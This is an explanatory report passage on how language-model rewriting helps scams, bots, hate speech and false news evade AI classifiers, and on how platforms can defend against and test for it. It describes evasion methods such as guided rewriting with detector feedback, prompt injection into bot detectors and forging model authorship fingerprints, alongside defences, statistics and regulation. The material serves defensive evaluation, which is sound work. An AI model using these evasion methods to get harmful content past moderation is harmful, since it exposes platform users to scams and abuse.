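Models that recognise their own text better also tend to favour it more. *The AI in the Mirror* (2025) reports that in Panickssery's study this held after fine-tuning, even when people would rate the competing texts about equally. But *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) points out that this is only a correlation. A model might write in a style it rates highly, and so favour its own text without recognising it. A model may also prefer its own text because that text is better, so *Breaking the Mirror* (2025) used the judgements of uninvolved models to identify unjustified preferences.

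The bot results have the same problem, since Llama might miss its own rewrites only because they are good. Comparing Llama and Gemma as both rewriters and detectors can remove the effect of general skill. In the zero-shot test, Llama missed 174 more bots per 1,000 with its own rewrites than with Gemma's, and Gemma also missed 137 more with Llama's rewrites than with its own. The difference of 37 is what remains after accounting for skill. The same calculation gives 227 for few-shot, 86 for feature-guided and 46 for classifier-guided rewriting. All four are positive, so both models seem to have had some extra difficulty with their own writing. However, only the few-shot result is large, and the feature-guided result compares runs whose false-positive rates suggest they were done under different conditions.

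ChatGPT shows the opposite pattern in Feng and colleagues' results. Its rewrites lowered the accuracy of BotPercent and BotRGCN more than Llama 2's did in all four kinds of rewriting, so they weren't weaker in general. But they lowered the accuracy of the fine-tuned ChatGPT vote less than Llama 2's did in every kind except rewriting guided by a summary of how bots and humans write. This makes it more plausible that the ChatGPT detectors picked up traces of ChatGPT's own writing, although most of the differences amount to fewer than 20 accounts.

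The contrast may arise because a prompted model judges a post by much the same criteria for human writing that it used to rewrite the post, while a fine-tuned model uses criteria learned from labels. Testing the prompted and fine-tuned versions of each model on every model's rewrites would show whether this is right.

Recognising a rewrite is also a different task from recognising a bot. Orenstein and Birman used Llama to judge whether an AI had rewritten an account's tweets. It flagged 92 percent of the accounts rewritten by Mistral, 80 percent of those rewritten by Llama itself, and 37 percent of unaltered accounts. Mistral's rewrites were thus the easiest to recognise as rewrites, even though they were usually the best at passing as human.

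### When a stronger model should be harder to evade

A stronger model may also better understand what a message is for. It might recognise that a library has no reason to ask for a PIN through a link, however polite the email is. In Tsipras and colleagues' terms, this raises p, the reliability of the strong feature. If p rises from 0.95 to 0.99, the upper limit on accuracy under attack rises from 19 to 99 percent for a classifier that is 99 percent accurate before the attack. Extra capability therefore helps against rewriting if it improves the model's grasp of purpose, but can hurt if it only adds more stylistic cues.

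Some evidence suggests that models can make this shift. *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (2024) found that larger models relied more on shortcuts when they answered directly, with or without examples, but that models were less affected when they reasoned step by step. A moderator that explains what a post is meant to achieve before labelling it might therefore benefit more from a stronger model than one that answers in a single word.

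The ability to infer intent should matter most when the attacker has to leave the harmful purpose in the text. A phishing email still has to get the victim to reveal a PIN, and a false claim has to remain specific enough to mislead. In bot detection, individual posts may be harmless, so this is where reliance on fragile features should matter most. If rewriting removes the repetition and odd style, even a very capable model may find no sign of automation in the text and will need metadata to detect the bot.

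Hate speech is somewhere in between, because a rewritten post must still be hostile to serve its purpose, but recognising the hostility may require local knowledge. A stronger model should help if it has that knowledge. It could do worse if its developers fine-tuned it on posts in which nearly all the hatred was crude, because it would then learn very precisely that crude wording means hate.

Researchers could separate these effects by writing each message in four versions, combining a harmful or harmless purpose with a suspicious or ordinary style. A stronger model should be harder to evade by rewriting if its verdicts depend more on purpose than a weaker model's do, and easier if they depend more on style. No such comparison seems to exist for the moderation models of 2025 or 2026.

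## Defences and what they cost legitimate users

A platform can always catch more rewritten scams or bots by flagging more of everything, but it then flags more legitimate content too. A defence is therefore worth having only if the extra harmful items it catches justify the extra legitimate ones it flags. Some defences only add a few lines to the classifier's prompt, while others use evidence that an attacker can't rewrite.

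### Warning the classifier

Orenstein and Birman tried adding three kinds of warning to their bot detector's prompt. The plain warning told the model that someone might have rewritten the account's text or inserted instructions into it. Another version added examples of such manipulation, and another named typical signs of it, such as repetitive patterns, a formal tone and changes of topic. The model still had to answer whether the account was a bot. For rewriting, they tested the warnings only against the zero-shot kind. These are the averages over the three rewriting models:

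| Warning | Llama TPR | Llama FPR | Llama accuracy | Gemma TPR | Gemma FPR | Gemma accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.770 | 0.150 | 0.810 | 0.340 | 0.064 | 0.638 |
| Plain | 0.951 | 0.365 | 0.793 | 0.424 | 0.162 | 0.631 |
| With examples | 0.928 | 0.241 | 0.843 | 0.225 | 0.064 | 0.581 |
| With named signs | 0.916 | 0.213 | 0.852 | 0.184 | 0.060 | 0.562 |

With the plain warning, Llama caught 18 more bots in every 100 but flagged 21 more humans in every 100, so its accuracy fell. On the imagined platform with 100,000 accounts, 5 percent of them bots, it would catch about 900 more bots and flag about 20,400 more humans. Naming the signs would be much better, catching about 730 more bots and flagging 6,000 more humans, though that is still eight more humans flagged for every additional bot caught.

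The sensitivity index d′ shows how much of the gain came from Llama answering "bot" more readily. Llama's d′ was 1.78 without a warning. If the plain warning had only lowered the threshold, Llama would have caught about 92 percent of the bots at its new FPR, but it caught 95 percent. With the named signs, a lower threshold alone would have caught 84 percent, but Llama caught 92 percent. Naming the signs therefore seems to have made Llama better at telling rewritten bots from humans, while the plain warning mostly made it more likely to answer "bot".

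None of the warnings raised Gemma's accuracy. With examples or named signs, it caught fewer bots than with no warning, while its false positive rate hardly changed. Gemma may have looked for the listed signs and cleared accounts that lacked them. If so, an attacker who guessed the list could evade detection by avoiding those signs, but nobody has tested this. Mistral improved the most, from catching about 5 percent of bots to 40 percent when the warning included examples.

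A warning that helps a classifier against rewriting can also make it more vulnerable to prompt injection. A warning that named the signs raised Llama's accuracy against all three kinds of injection, but the version with examples lowered its accuracy against one of them from 0.569 to 0.024.

No published test appears to measure whether such warnings help a 2025 or 2026 model classify rewritten text.

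### Checking whether someone rewrote the text

Before classifying an account, an operator can also check whether an AI has rewritten its text. Llama's plain check, mentioned earlier, flagged an average of 84 percent of the rewritten accounts but also 37 percent of the unaltered ones. If all 5,000 bots on the imagined platform rewrote their tweets, the check would flag about 4,200 of them and 35,000 humans, so nearly nine in ten flagged accounts would belong to people.

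Naming telltale signs had worked best as a warning, but it made this check worse. With the signs named, Llama flagged 83 to 94 percent of the rewritten accounts but also 62 percent of the unaltered ones. Without them, Gemma flagged only 28 percent of the unaltered accounts, but it caught just 48 percent of its own rewrites. Mistral, given the signs, recognised 96 percent of its own rewrites but only 36 percent of Llama's. A platform doesn't know which model an attacker uses, so it can't choose the check that suits the attack.

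The check that Sultana and colleagues built missed nearly all the guided rewrites and flagged up to 32 percent of the clean texts. The published percentages match the number of successful attacks in each test, so the clean texts were probably the original versions of the same harmful messages. If so, the 32 percent does not estimate how often the check would flag legitimate users, but it does suggest that the check responded to offensive content rather than signs of rewriting. When GPT-4o screened toxic comments, it flagged 26 percent of the clean ones but only 4 percent of the rewrites from the dynamic attack.

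They also tested a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. Random strings of characters have high perplexity, so such a filter can catch attacks that add gibberish. But fluent rewrites look like ordinary text, and the filter missed 77 to 100 percent of them when its threshold was set to flag 1 percent of clean texts.

### Combining several models

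Since no single defence restored the original accuracy for every model, Orenstein and Birman combined several of them in a system called LSABRE. It processes each account in three layers:

1. In the detection layer, several combinations of model and prompt read the account in parallel and vote on whether someone has manipulated its content.
2. If the vote is yes, the prevention layer adds warnings or other defensive instructions to the bot detector's prompt. Other accounts skip this layer.
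3. In the classification layer, the detector labels the account as a bot or a human.

In the earlier notation, if P′ is the prompt with the possibly altered content and P* is the same prompt with defensive instructions, the system returns D(P*) for accounts that the vote flags and D(P′) for the rest. Orenstein and Birman report these results:

| | Accuracy | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence | 0.900 | 0.929 | 0.129 |
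| Attack, no defence | 0.725 | 0.561 | 0.111 |
| LSABRE | 0.862 | 0.855 | 0.130 |

LSABRE appears to recover nearly 14 of the 17.5 points of accuracy lost to the attack, with almost no additional false flags. But the rows may not be comparable. The first two average the results for Llama and Gemma, leaving out Mistral. The attack row matches the average of all 24 rewriting tests on those two models, so it contains no prompt injection. The paper doesn't specify which attacks or detectors the LSABRE row covers.

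Both components chosen to classify rewritten accounts are versions of Llama. Without any defence, Llama's accuracy averaged 0.845 over its 12 rewriting tests. If most of LSABRE's verdicts come from Llama, the defence may have added less than two points, and the rest of the apparent gain comes from no longer relying on Gemma.

LSABRE also hardly improves on the best single prompt. Against zero-shot rewriting, Llama with the named signs had an accuracy of 0.852 and a d′ of 2.17, while LSABRE had 0.862 and 2.18. The two seem about equally good at telling bots from humans, but LSABRE flags 13 percent of humans, compared with Llama's 21 percent, and misses 14 or 15 percent of bots, compared with Llama's 8 percent. Most platforms would prefer LSABRE's balance, because most of their users are human. But LSABRE needs more computing, because each of its five checks has to process the account before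 the detector does.

Orenstein and Birman chose the components that had done best in their earlier tests. They don't describe a separate set of accounts for scoring the finished system, so they probably chose its parts and scored it on the same 2,000 accounts, which would make the result look better than it would on new ones. Some choices also depend on which model did the rewriting. For example, they included Mistral's check because it recognised Mistral's own rewrites best, and it might do badly if the attacker used a fourth model.

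According to the paper's abstract, LSABRE keeps its accuracy "even under strong adaptive adversarial attacks". An adaptive attack normally adjusts to the defence, for instance by trying rewrites on LSABRE until one passes. The paper describes no such attack, so the 86 percent figure applies to an attacker who doesn't know the defence exists.

### Training on rewritten text

An operator who can fine-tune the classifier can add rewritten texts to its training data under their original labels. If the same false story appears in several styles and is always labelled fake, style becomes less useful as a cue and the classifier has to rely more on other features.

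*AdSent*, a detector developed by Tahmasebi and colleagues, takes this furthest. They had a language model rewrite every training article, real and fake, in a neutral tone, then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the results. The system rewrites each new article in the same way before classifying it. A propagandist gains little from a neutral tone if every article has one when it is classified. Tone should also be less likely to cause an honest but emotional report to be classified as fake.

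Tahmasebi and colleagues report that AdSent was more accurate and more robust than the detectors they compared it with, including on datasets and attacks it hadn't trained on. One of the three test sets has only 90 articles, so a single verdict changes accuracy by more than a percentage point. AdSent must also fully rewrite every incoming article, which is expensive for a platform with millions of posts.

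Training on several styles also helped a detector of fake news in short videos. *Exposing Cross-Modal Consistency for Fake News Detection in Short-Form Videos* (2026) combined each caption with neutral, formal and sensational rewrites. The detector performed worse on both datasets when it used only the original captions. The paper suggests that real captions stay consistent with the video when their style changes, whereas fake ones become less consistent with it.

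In *RADAR*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a detector against an attacker that also improved. In each of five rounds, the attacker, a small language model, turned 500 real news articles into fakes by changing their facts. For example, it changed a report that the cause of an explosion was unknown into one blaming a badly sealed gas line. The detector then trained on the 500 fakes and 500 new real articles. Between rounds, the attacker received feedback on which words had led the detector to flag an article, why the article was caught and how to improve the next version. The detector could also consult three related passages from a collection of about 811,000 news articles.

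Ma and colleagues report that the detector generally improved over the rounds, beat general-purpose language models with access to the same kind of evidence, and also did better on fakes from an attacker it hadn't seen. But this attacker invented new falsehoods in a sober style rather than disguising existing ones, so the results apply only indirectly to rewriting.

The detector may also flag a true story as fake if the reporter used a language model to tidy it up. In each round of training, every fake came from a language model and every real article was an original, so the detector could have learned to treat traces of machine writing as evidence of falsehood. The test with an unseen attacker doesn't rule this out if that attacker's fakes were machine-written too. AdSent largely avoids this problem by rewriting real and fake articles alike.

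Adversarial training works best against attacks similar to those in the training data. Howe and colleagues found that it was less effective even when they only moved a string of gibberish to another part of the text. A new rewriting style could also make it less effective, so operators would need to keep adding examples to the training data.

Sultana and colleagues suggest training the rewriting models to refuse to produce messages that closely resemble spam. This could stop only attackers who use a model trained to refuse.

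### Paraphrasing the input before classification

Another defence has a language model paraphrase each text before the classifier reads it. This works well when an attack depends on small, precise changes. *Reformulation is All You Need* (2025) used GPT-4o to paraphrase altered texts, summarise them, or translate them into another language and back. The accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa recovered to over 75 percent, with little effect on unaltered texts. *ExplainableGuard* (2025) has a language model find and repair individual words, for example by changing "gurl" back to "girl", and reports a much lower attack success rate.

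A full rewrite leaves nothing comparable to repair. If a scammer has already replaced a threat with a friendly reminder, paraphrasing gives the classifier another friendly reminder. Sultana and colleagues measured how often paraphrasing made the classifier catch a successful rewrite again. The ranges cover both attacks and both target models:

| Kind of text | Rewrites caught again after paraphrasing |
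|---|---|
| Spam text messages | 16–40% |
| Other spam | 14–27% |
| Hate speech | 0–4% |
| Toxic comments | 1–8% |
| False political claims | 0–10% |

Developers train language models not to write hateful content, so defensive paraphrasing often softened hate speech and toxic comments further, making them harder to detect. A platform that paraphrased every post this way could miss hate speech that nobody had tried to disguise.

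Orenstein and Birman left paraphrasing out of their bot tests because it lowers performance on unaltered data. *Reformulation is All You Need* reports a small effect, but its classifiers sorted news by topic and film reviews by sentiment. Paraphrasing preserves topic and opinion well, but it may erase the repetition and odd phrasing that a bot detector needs. AdSent can tolerate the loss of style because its classifier was trained on text in the same neutral tone.

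### Using evidence outside the text

The account history that Katyal used, such as an account's age and follower counts, stays the same however well a bot writes. The first of Katyal's two tests made the bots' tweets look more human by applying simple rules to them, as described earlier. The second was a worst case. It replaced measurements of the bots' text, such as length and number of links, with values drawn at random from human accounts. The table gives the share of humans flagged and bots missed before any rewriting, followed by the AUC (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect):

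| Classifier uses | Humans flagged | Bots missed | AUC, original | AUC, rules applied | AUC, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 13.0% | 32.2% | 0.842 | 0.785 | 0.466 |
| Account history | 3.4% | 11.8% | 0.981 | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| Both | 2.2% | 10.2% | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.978 |

In the worst case, the text classifier did slightly worse than guessing. Katyal expects the effect of a real language model to fall between the two tests. The account-history classifier's AUC couldn't change, so its high initial accuracy and the slight improvement from adding text are more informative. The combined classifier lost very little in the worst case, which suggests that a platform can keep using text as long as it relies mainly on other evidence.

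Account history also flagged fewer humans, about a quarter as many as the text classifier. On the imagined platform, it would flag about 3,200 humans and 4,400 bots. That is still many innocent people, but far fewer than the warned versions of Llama would flag. The comparison is rough because Katyal used different accounts.

An attacker would have to change several things at once to defeat this classifier. The bots' accounts were on average almost 1,000 days younger than the humans', had fewer followers, and were more likely to keep the default profile settings. The AUC was still 0.971 without the features based on daily rates and account age. The simplest solution is to buy or steal an old account, which comes with a believable history. An operator could also create accounts and let them build up ordinary activity for years. Katyal suggests looking for sudden changes in behaviour, such as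 a quiet hobby account starting to post coordinated political messages, but didn't test this.

Attackers can also manufacture other evidence from outside the text. Wei and colleagues review research on attacks that use fake shares and reposts to make false stories look popular, and attacks that add selected comments from real users to mislead a detector. These attacks usually require more accounts or time than rewriting a post.

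Defences that use account history are most likely to wrongly flag new users, whose accounts are young and have few followers. Katyal found that the classifier did worst on the least active quarter of accounts, with an AUC of 0.957, but didn't report how many new users it flagged. The data are from 2017 and 2018, when 46 percent of the human accounts in the sample had a verified badge, compared with 1 percent of the bots. Now that anyone can buy a badge, a classifier trained on current accounts would probably be somewhat less accurate.

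### Honest users who edit their text

Any defence that treats signs of rewriting as suspicious risks flagging legitimate users, such as a student who corrects an essay with a language model or someone who uses one for every public post in a second language. The bot experiments can't show how large this risk is, because the accounts came from 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Hardly any of the unaltered accounts that Llama flagged as rewritten can have contained text edited with a chatbot. Today, some of the accounts flagged would belong to legitimate users who had edited their posts with one.

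The best evidence on edited text comes from detectors of machine writing. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 detectors on 135,389 academic documents by non-native English speakers, before and after professional editing by a native speaker. The author and content stayed the same, so any change in a detector's score came from the wording.

Detectors flagged anywhere from 0 to 100 percent of the original documents from 2018 to 2022, which were treated as human-written. The four detectors that rely only on word predictability flagged nearly everything. Editing raised the share falsely flagged from 25 to 32 percent for Fast-DetectGPT, which compares a text's probability with that of similar wordings, but lowered it from 17 to 8 percent for MAGE, a trained classifier. A writer therefore can't know whether better English will make a false accusation more or less likely.

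Four of the detectors flagged fewer than 1 percent of the originals, so false flags aren't inevitable. But the study didn't test text known to be machine-written, and a detector that never flagged anything would do just as well on this measure. One of the three researchers works for the editing company that supplied the documents. Academic papers are longer and more formal than social media posts, and people edited them, so the rates don't apply directly to moderation.

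*AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) tested detectors on human-written articles that language models had only polished. The polishing made the detectors significantly less accurate. One detector performed well on articles polished by most of the models but tended to classify those polished by Llama-3-70B as machine-written. Honest users' risk of being misclassified therefore depends partly on which writing assistant they use.

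A platform can reduce the harm by using signs of rewriting only to decide which accounts need a closer look. LSABRE does this to some extent, since a flagged account goes to a detector with a modified prompt and can still be classified as human. Katyal recommends that people review a classifier's results before a platform acts on them. Reviewers would still have many cases to examine if the first check flagged a third of all users.

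Relying on the classifier's own confidence is a poor way to reduce that number. Singh and colleagues advise against using it to decide which verdicts to trust when someone may have changed a text's style, and they recommend extra scrutiny for emotional articles. That scrutiny could protect true stories that a model flags because of their tone. But it would do little to catch false stories written in a neutral tone, and honest people who write emotionally would face review more often than propagandists who carefully keep a neutral tone.

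## How to test a classifier against rewriting before deployment

An operator can learn a lot about how a classifier handles rewriting from a few hundred harmful messages, several rewriting models and some people to check the results. A company that wants to test a scam filter before switching it on could proceed as follows:

1. Choose the model version, prompt, threshold and temperature, and keep them the same throughout.
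2. Collect harmful and legitimate messages, classify them all, and set aside the harmful ones that the filter catches.
3. Have several language models rewrite each of these once, in response to a plain request and without feedback.
4. Have people check whether each rewrite is still harmful, without telling them the filter's verdicts.
5. Classify the rewrites in the same run as the unchanged originals and the legitimate messages, some of them also rewritten.
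6. Report the evasion rate for each rewriting model, and the FPR, with confidence intervals.
7. Try guided rewriting.

### Choosing messages and controls

The harmful messages should come from many senders, and preferably from after the model's training, so that it can't have memorised them. The company's own records mostly contain scams that an earlier filter caught, which may be the easy ones. Adding user reports or a random sample of human-labelled messages reduces this bias. Scams that the new filter misses even before rewriting don't count towards the evasion rate, but they should be rewritten too, because the company needs the true positive rate over all scams to decide whether to use the filter.

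The company should test exactly the model it will run. Many operators save money by storing a model's weights at lower numerical precision. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that this can make a model less robust to attack. A good result for the full-precision version may therefore not hold for the lower-precision one.

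Suppose the filter catches 375 scams and a language model rewrites each of them. Reviewers judge that 75 of the rewrites are no longer scams, perhaps because the payment link is gone. The filter passes 66 of the remaining 300, so the evasion rate, which measures the filter's performance, is 22 percent. The attacker's yield is 66 out of 375, or about 18 percent, because it also counts the 75 failed rewrites. Any refusals by the rewriting model count as failures in the attacker's yield too, but the company should report them separately, since a real attacker could switch to a model that doesn't refuse.

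Running the unchanged originals through the filter again shows how much of the 22 percent comes from rewriting. A filter catches some borderline scams only by luck, and a test that starts with caught scams includes them. If six of the 300 originals pass on the second run, about two of the 22 percentage points may not come from rewriting. The second run also shows whether something else, such as the software, changed between the two rounds.

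Testing the filter on rewritten legitimate messages checks for false positives. A shopkeeper, for example, might use a language model to polish a message to customers. If the filter flags 1 percent of the original legitimate messages but 8 percent of the polished ones, it may be reacting to machine-written style. Some of its success against rewritten scams may then come from flagging that style, which also causes it to flag legitimate users' messages.

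The plain rewrite comes before guided attacks because it is cheap and because many real attackers use simple methods. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing web pages that passed uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to evade the detector, with techniques such as cropping and blurring images instead of mathematical optimisation. (A more sophisticated attack might have fooled the detector completely, and then it would not have been among the uncertain cases.)

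The company can also compare the plain result with the guided one. If 22 percent of scams pass after one plain rewrite and 30 percent pass after ten rounds with feedback, most of the problem exists without feedback, and hiding the filter's verdicts from senders would not solve it.

### How much a few hundred messages can show

Suppose none of the 300 rewrites had passed. The true evasion rate could still be above zero. If it is p, and the messages are independent, the chance of seeing no evasions is

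(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

This equals 5 percent when p is 0.00994, so the company can say with 95 percent confidence that the evasion rate is below about 1 percent. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of messages, so showing that the rate is below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 messages with no evasions. The bound applies only to this kind of rewriting by this model, and may not hold for another model or another request.

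If 66 of 300 messages evade the classifier, the Wilson interval, a standard method, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 18 to 27 percent for the evasion rate. Bethany and colleagues, who used 500 claims, report margins of plus or minus 4.3 points for their attack on modern fact-checkers. Halving the margin requires about four times as many messages.

The false positive rate usually needs a larger sample, because it applies to far more messages once the filter is running. If the filter flags three of 300 legitimate messages, the confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 2.9 percent. For a service that handles 99,000 legitimate messages a day, that means about 340 to 2,900 false flags a day. With 30 flags in 3,000 legitimate messages, the interval narrows to between 0.7 and 1.4 percent.

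These calculations assume that the messages are independent. If the 300 scams are five near-copies each of 60 templates, and the copies always pass or fail together, the test has only 60 independent results. Zero evasions would show only that the evasion rate is below about 5 percent. Having three models rewrite 100 scams doesn't produce 300 independent results either, because a scam that is easy for one model to disguise is probably easy for the others.

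In *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested rewrites that make one language model's writing look like another's, with many rewrites of each document. To calculate confidence intervals for the success rate, they repeatedly drew a random sample of documents, allowing repeats, and worked out the rate each time. They sampled whole documents so that all the rewrites of a document stayed together. A company could sample whole scam templates or senders in the same way.

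If the company tests several rewriting models, it will focus on the one with the highest evasion rate, since an attacker could choose that model too. But the highest measured rate tends to overstate that model's true rate, because it is partly due to chance. Testing the model again on new scams gives a more accurate estimate.

### Several tries at the same message

An attacker whose first rewrite fails can try again. If each try has an independent 22 percent chance of success, at least one of three tries would succeed slightly more than half the time (1 − 0.78³ = 0.525).

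In practice, tries on the same message are rarely independent. Some scams contain something no rewrite can remove and the filter nearly always detects, such as a known fraudulent phone number. Others are suspicious only because of their style. Suppose a fifth of the scams pass 90 percent of the time after a rewrite, and the rest pass 5 percent of the time. The average is still 22 percent. After three tries, nearly all of the first group and 14 percent of the second will have passed at least once, so the total is only 31 percent of all scams.

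Tries can also be correlated because the rewriting model may produce almost the same text each time. But an attacker who learns from failures may do better on the third try than on the first. The company should therefore measure the three-try rate directly, by making three rewrites of each scam and counting the scams for which at least one passes, rather than calculate it from the one-try rate. It can also limit the number of tries in practice by blocking senders after their first caught scam, although that won't stop an attacker with many accounts.

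### Comparing two filters on the same messages

If the company is choosing between two filters, A and B, it should give both the same rewrites. The following invented results are for 300 rewritten scams whose originals both filters caught:

| | B catches | B misses |
|---|---|---|
| A catches | 200 | 20 |
| A misses | 40 | 40 |

A misses 80 scams and B misses 60, so their evasion rates are 26.7 and 20 percent. The 240 scams on which the filters agree don't help to tell which is better. If the filters were equally robust, the other 60 should split roughly evenly, like coin tosses. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from even:

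(40 − 20) / √60 = 2.6 standard errors.

Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about 1 percent of the time. The 95 percent interval for B's advantage is about 2 to 12 percentage points.

If the company treated the results as coming from two separate sets of 300 scams, the difference would be only 1.9 standard errors, which chance would produce about 5 percent of the time. Pairing the results makes the comparison more precise because both filters face the same easy and difficult scams.

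This comparison of robustness covers only scams that both filters originally caught. To decide which filter to use, the company should compare how many scams each catches in total after rewriting, including any the other originally missed. In a guided attack, each filter's feedback leads to different rewrites, but the company can still pair the results by original scam.

### When the less accurate filter is the better choice

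Now take two other invented filters, C and D. C is more accurate on ordinary messages, but D holds up better when scammers rewrite:

| | Filter C | Filter D |
|---|---|---|
| TPR on original scams | 95% | 90% |
| TPR on rewritten scams | 60% | 80% |
| FPR | 1.0% | 1.5% |

The service receives 100,000 messages a day, of which 1 percent are scams. Every day, C wrongly flags 990 legitimate messages and D wrongly flags 1,485. Suppose that a missed scam costs $10 on average, counting victims' losses and support, and that a false flag costs $1. The daily cost then depends on how many of the scams have been through a rewriting model:

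| Share of scams rewritten | Scams C misses | Cost of C | Scams D misses | Cost of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | $1,490 | 100 | $2,485 |
| Half | 225 | $3,240 | 150 | $2,985 |
| All | 400 | $4,990 | 200 | $3,485 |

D becomes cheaper than C once scammers rewrite more than about 40 percent of their messages. A tester who compared only accuracy would miss this, because C would make fewer errors than D even if scammers rewrote every message (1,390 a day against 1,685).

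In general, D is the better choice when

m × h × (miss rate of C − miss rate of D) > f × (1 − h) × (FPR of D − FPR of C),

where m is the cost of a miss, f the cost of a false flag and h the share of messages that are harmful. The left side is what D saves by missing fewer scams, and the right side is what it costs in extra false flags. If a miss cost only $5, D would become cheaper once scammers rewrote about 60 percent of their messages. If it cost less than about $2.50, C would always be cheaper. The base rate matters too. With half of the scams rewritten and the original costs, D is better only if scams make up more than about 0.7 percent of messages.

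Before choosing D, the company should check whether making C stricter would bring the same benefit. If C's scores follow the bell curves described earlier, lowering its threshold until it flags 1.5 percent of legitimate messages, as D does, would raise its TPR on rewritten scams from 60 to only about 66 percent, still far below D's.

The 40 percent break-even point is also imprecise. If both TPRs on rewritten scams come from a test with 300 scams, C's could be from 54 to 65 percent and D's from 75 to 84 percent, so the break-even point could be from 29 to 68 percent. A company that expects scammers to rewrite about half of their messages would need a larger test to choose between C and D with confidence.

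That expectation shouldn't rest only on what scammers do today, because the choice of filter affects how much they gain by rewriting. Rewriting raises a scam's chance of getting through from 5 to 40 percent against C, but only from 10 to 20 percent against D, so scammers would have more reason to start rewriting if the company chose C.

### Keeping some attacks out of development

If the company adjusts the filter's prompt until it catches a set of rewrites that previously fooled it, the catch rate on those same rewrites will overstate how well the filter works. Testing on new scams isn't enough if the same model rewrites them in response to the same request, since the filter may only be better at detecting patterns in that model's rewrites. The company should reserve some scams, at least one rewriting model and at least one kind of request for the final test, and look at those results only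 after it has finished making changes.

Yuan and colleagues' study of forged authorship is a good example of keeping the data used to develop an attack separate from the data used to test it. For each of four kinds of text, they made two non-overlapping collections of documents and had four language models summarise every document. They used one collection to develop the attack, including a substitute classifier to practise on. They used the other to train the classifiers that judged the attack and to supply the summaries for the final test. The attack never queried these classifiers.

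The classifiers identified the correct source model for 85.9 percent of unaltered summaries. After rewriting, they classified 60.8 percent of summaries as coming from the model the attacker chose. The attack had no contact with the classifiers, so it can't have succeeded by adapting to their individual quirks. However, both collections used the same language models and kinds of text, so the test doesn't show how well the attack works with others.

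The company has to test its filter on attacks it has never encountered, just as Yuan and colleagues tested their attack on new classifiers. Vassilev and colleagues likewise write that a good defence must work against unforeseen attacks, and recommend that people who propose a defence also try to break it. They cite a study in which researchers defeated 13 published defences by designing attacks specifically for them.

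Bethany and colleagues looked for patterns in the rewrites that had fooled fact-checkers, then built a defence that targets complicated sentences and hedging. They report that it reduced the attack's success rate by up to 65 percent. An attacker who knew about the defence could write short, direct sentences instead, so the most useful additional test would be an attack that avoids both patterns.

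The forgery study also gives a reason to include trained rewriting models among the guided attacks. Yuan and colleagues used the substitute classifier to search for successful rewrites, then trained a small, 4-billion-parameter model to produce similar ones in a single pass. An attacker who did this for scams would not leave a series of failed attempts for the company to notice.

If the company changes the filter because of a result on the reserved attacks, it has used those attacks for development and needs new ones for the next final test.

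### Retesting when the model changes

Many operators use a model hosted by another company, and it can change without the operator doing anything. Orenstein and Birman suspected model updates when their detectors did worse in the retest. A test result therefore applies to the version tested, and the operator should record that version along with the prompt, threshold, date and every verdict. If the provider offers a fixed version, using it makes unannounced changes less likely.

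The company can also run a set of unchanged messages through the filter every week. Suppose the filter misses ten known scams it used to catch and catches two it used to miss. By the same paired test, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 4 percent of the time. This result justifies a closer look but doesn't establish that the model has changed. If the company reacts to every result that chance would produce less than 5 percent of the time, it can expect up to two or three false alarms a year, so it should repeat the weekly check before repeating the whole test.

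The weekly set should include some rewritten scams, because an update could change how the filter handles polite scams without affecting the crude ones. The company should run the full test whenever the prompt, threshold or model changes, as when Meta replaced Gemini with Muse Spark. A new model's scores may be on a different scale, so the company should first choose a threshold that gives the same FPR as before. The release of a better rewriting model is another reason to retest, even if the filter hasn't changed.

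### What NIST recommends and what EU law requires

In NIST's voluntary guide, Vassilev and colleagues recommend testing defences against strong attacks that adapt to them, and measuring accuracy and robustness together. They suggest plotting the two against each other. A filter that is worse than another on both is a bad choice, but when each filter is better on one, as with C and D, the operator has to decide which quality matters more. The guide doesn't set a pass mark or recommend how much risk to accept. Vassilev and colleagues also caution that testing before deployment can make a successful attack too difficult for many would-be attackers but can't rule out every attack, so they advise considering other protections as well for high-stakes uses.

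The EU's AI Act is binding, but only for some classifiers. Article 15 (reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page) requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, this includes measures against "adversarial examples or model evasion", which are inputs designed to make the model err. Scams rewritten to pass a filter would count. Honest users' edits seem closer to a separate paragraph, which requires resilience to errors and inconsistencies that arise when people use the system.

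Article 15 of the EU AI Act leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, and doesn't specify a test, a maximum evasion rate or a minimum number of items. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), Nolte and colleagues identify shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect their legal terms with the terms used in machine-learning research, partly to help develop such methods.

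Whether the law applies depends on what the classifier is for. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. It does not list spam filtering or ordinary social media moderation, so Article 15 probably would not cover most of the classifiers discussed here. It could cover a classifier that screens job applications, and applicants have an obvious reason to reword their CVs with a language model.

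The duty to comply falls mainly on providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name. The *Article 15* summary by Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, also includes deployers, the organisations that use the system. One way it lists to demonstrate compliance is through completed robustness test reports, which could include a record of the test described here.

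These duties have not yet taken effect. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July. The European Commission's timeline now gives 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Some systems already on the market have a grace period, and the amendment clarifies its scope, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

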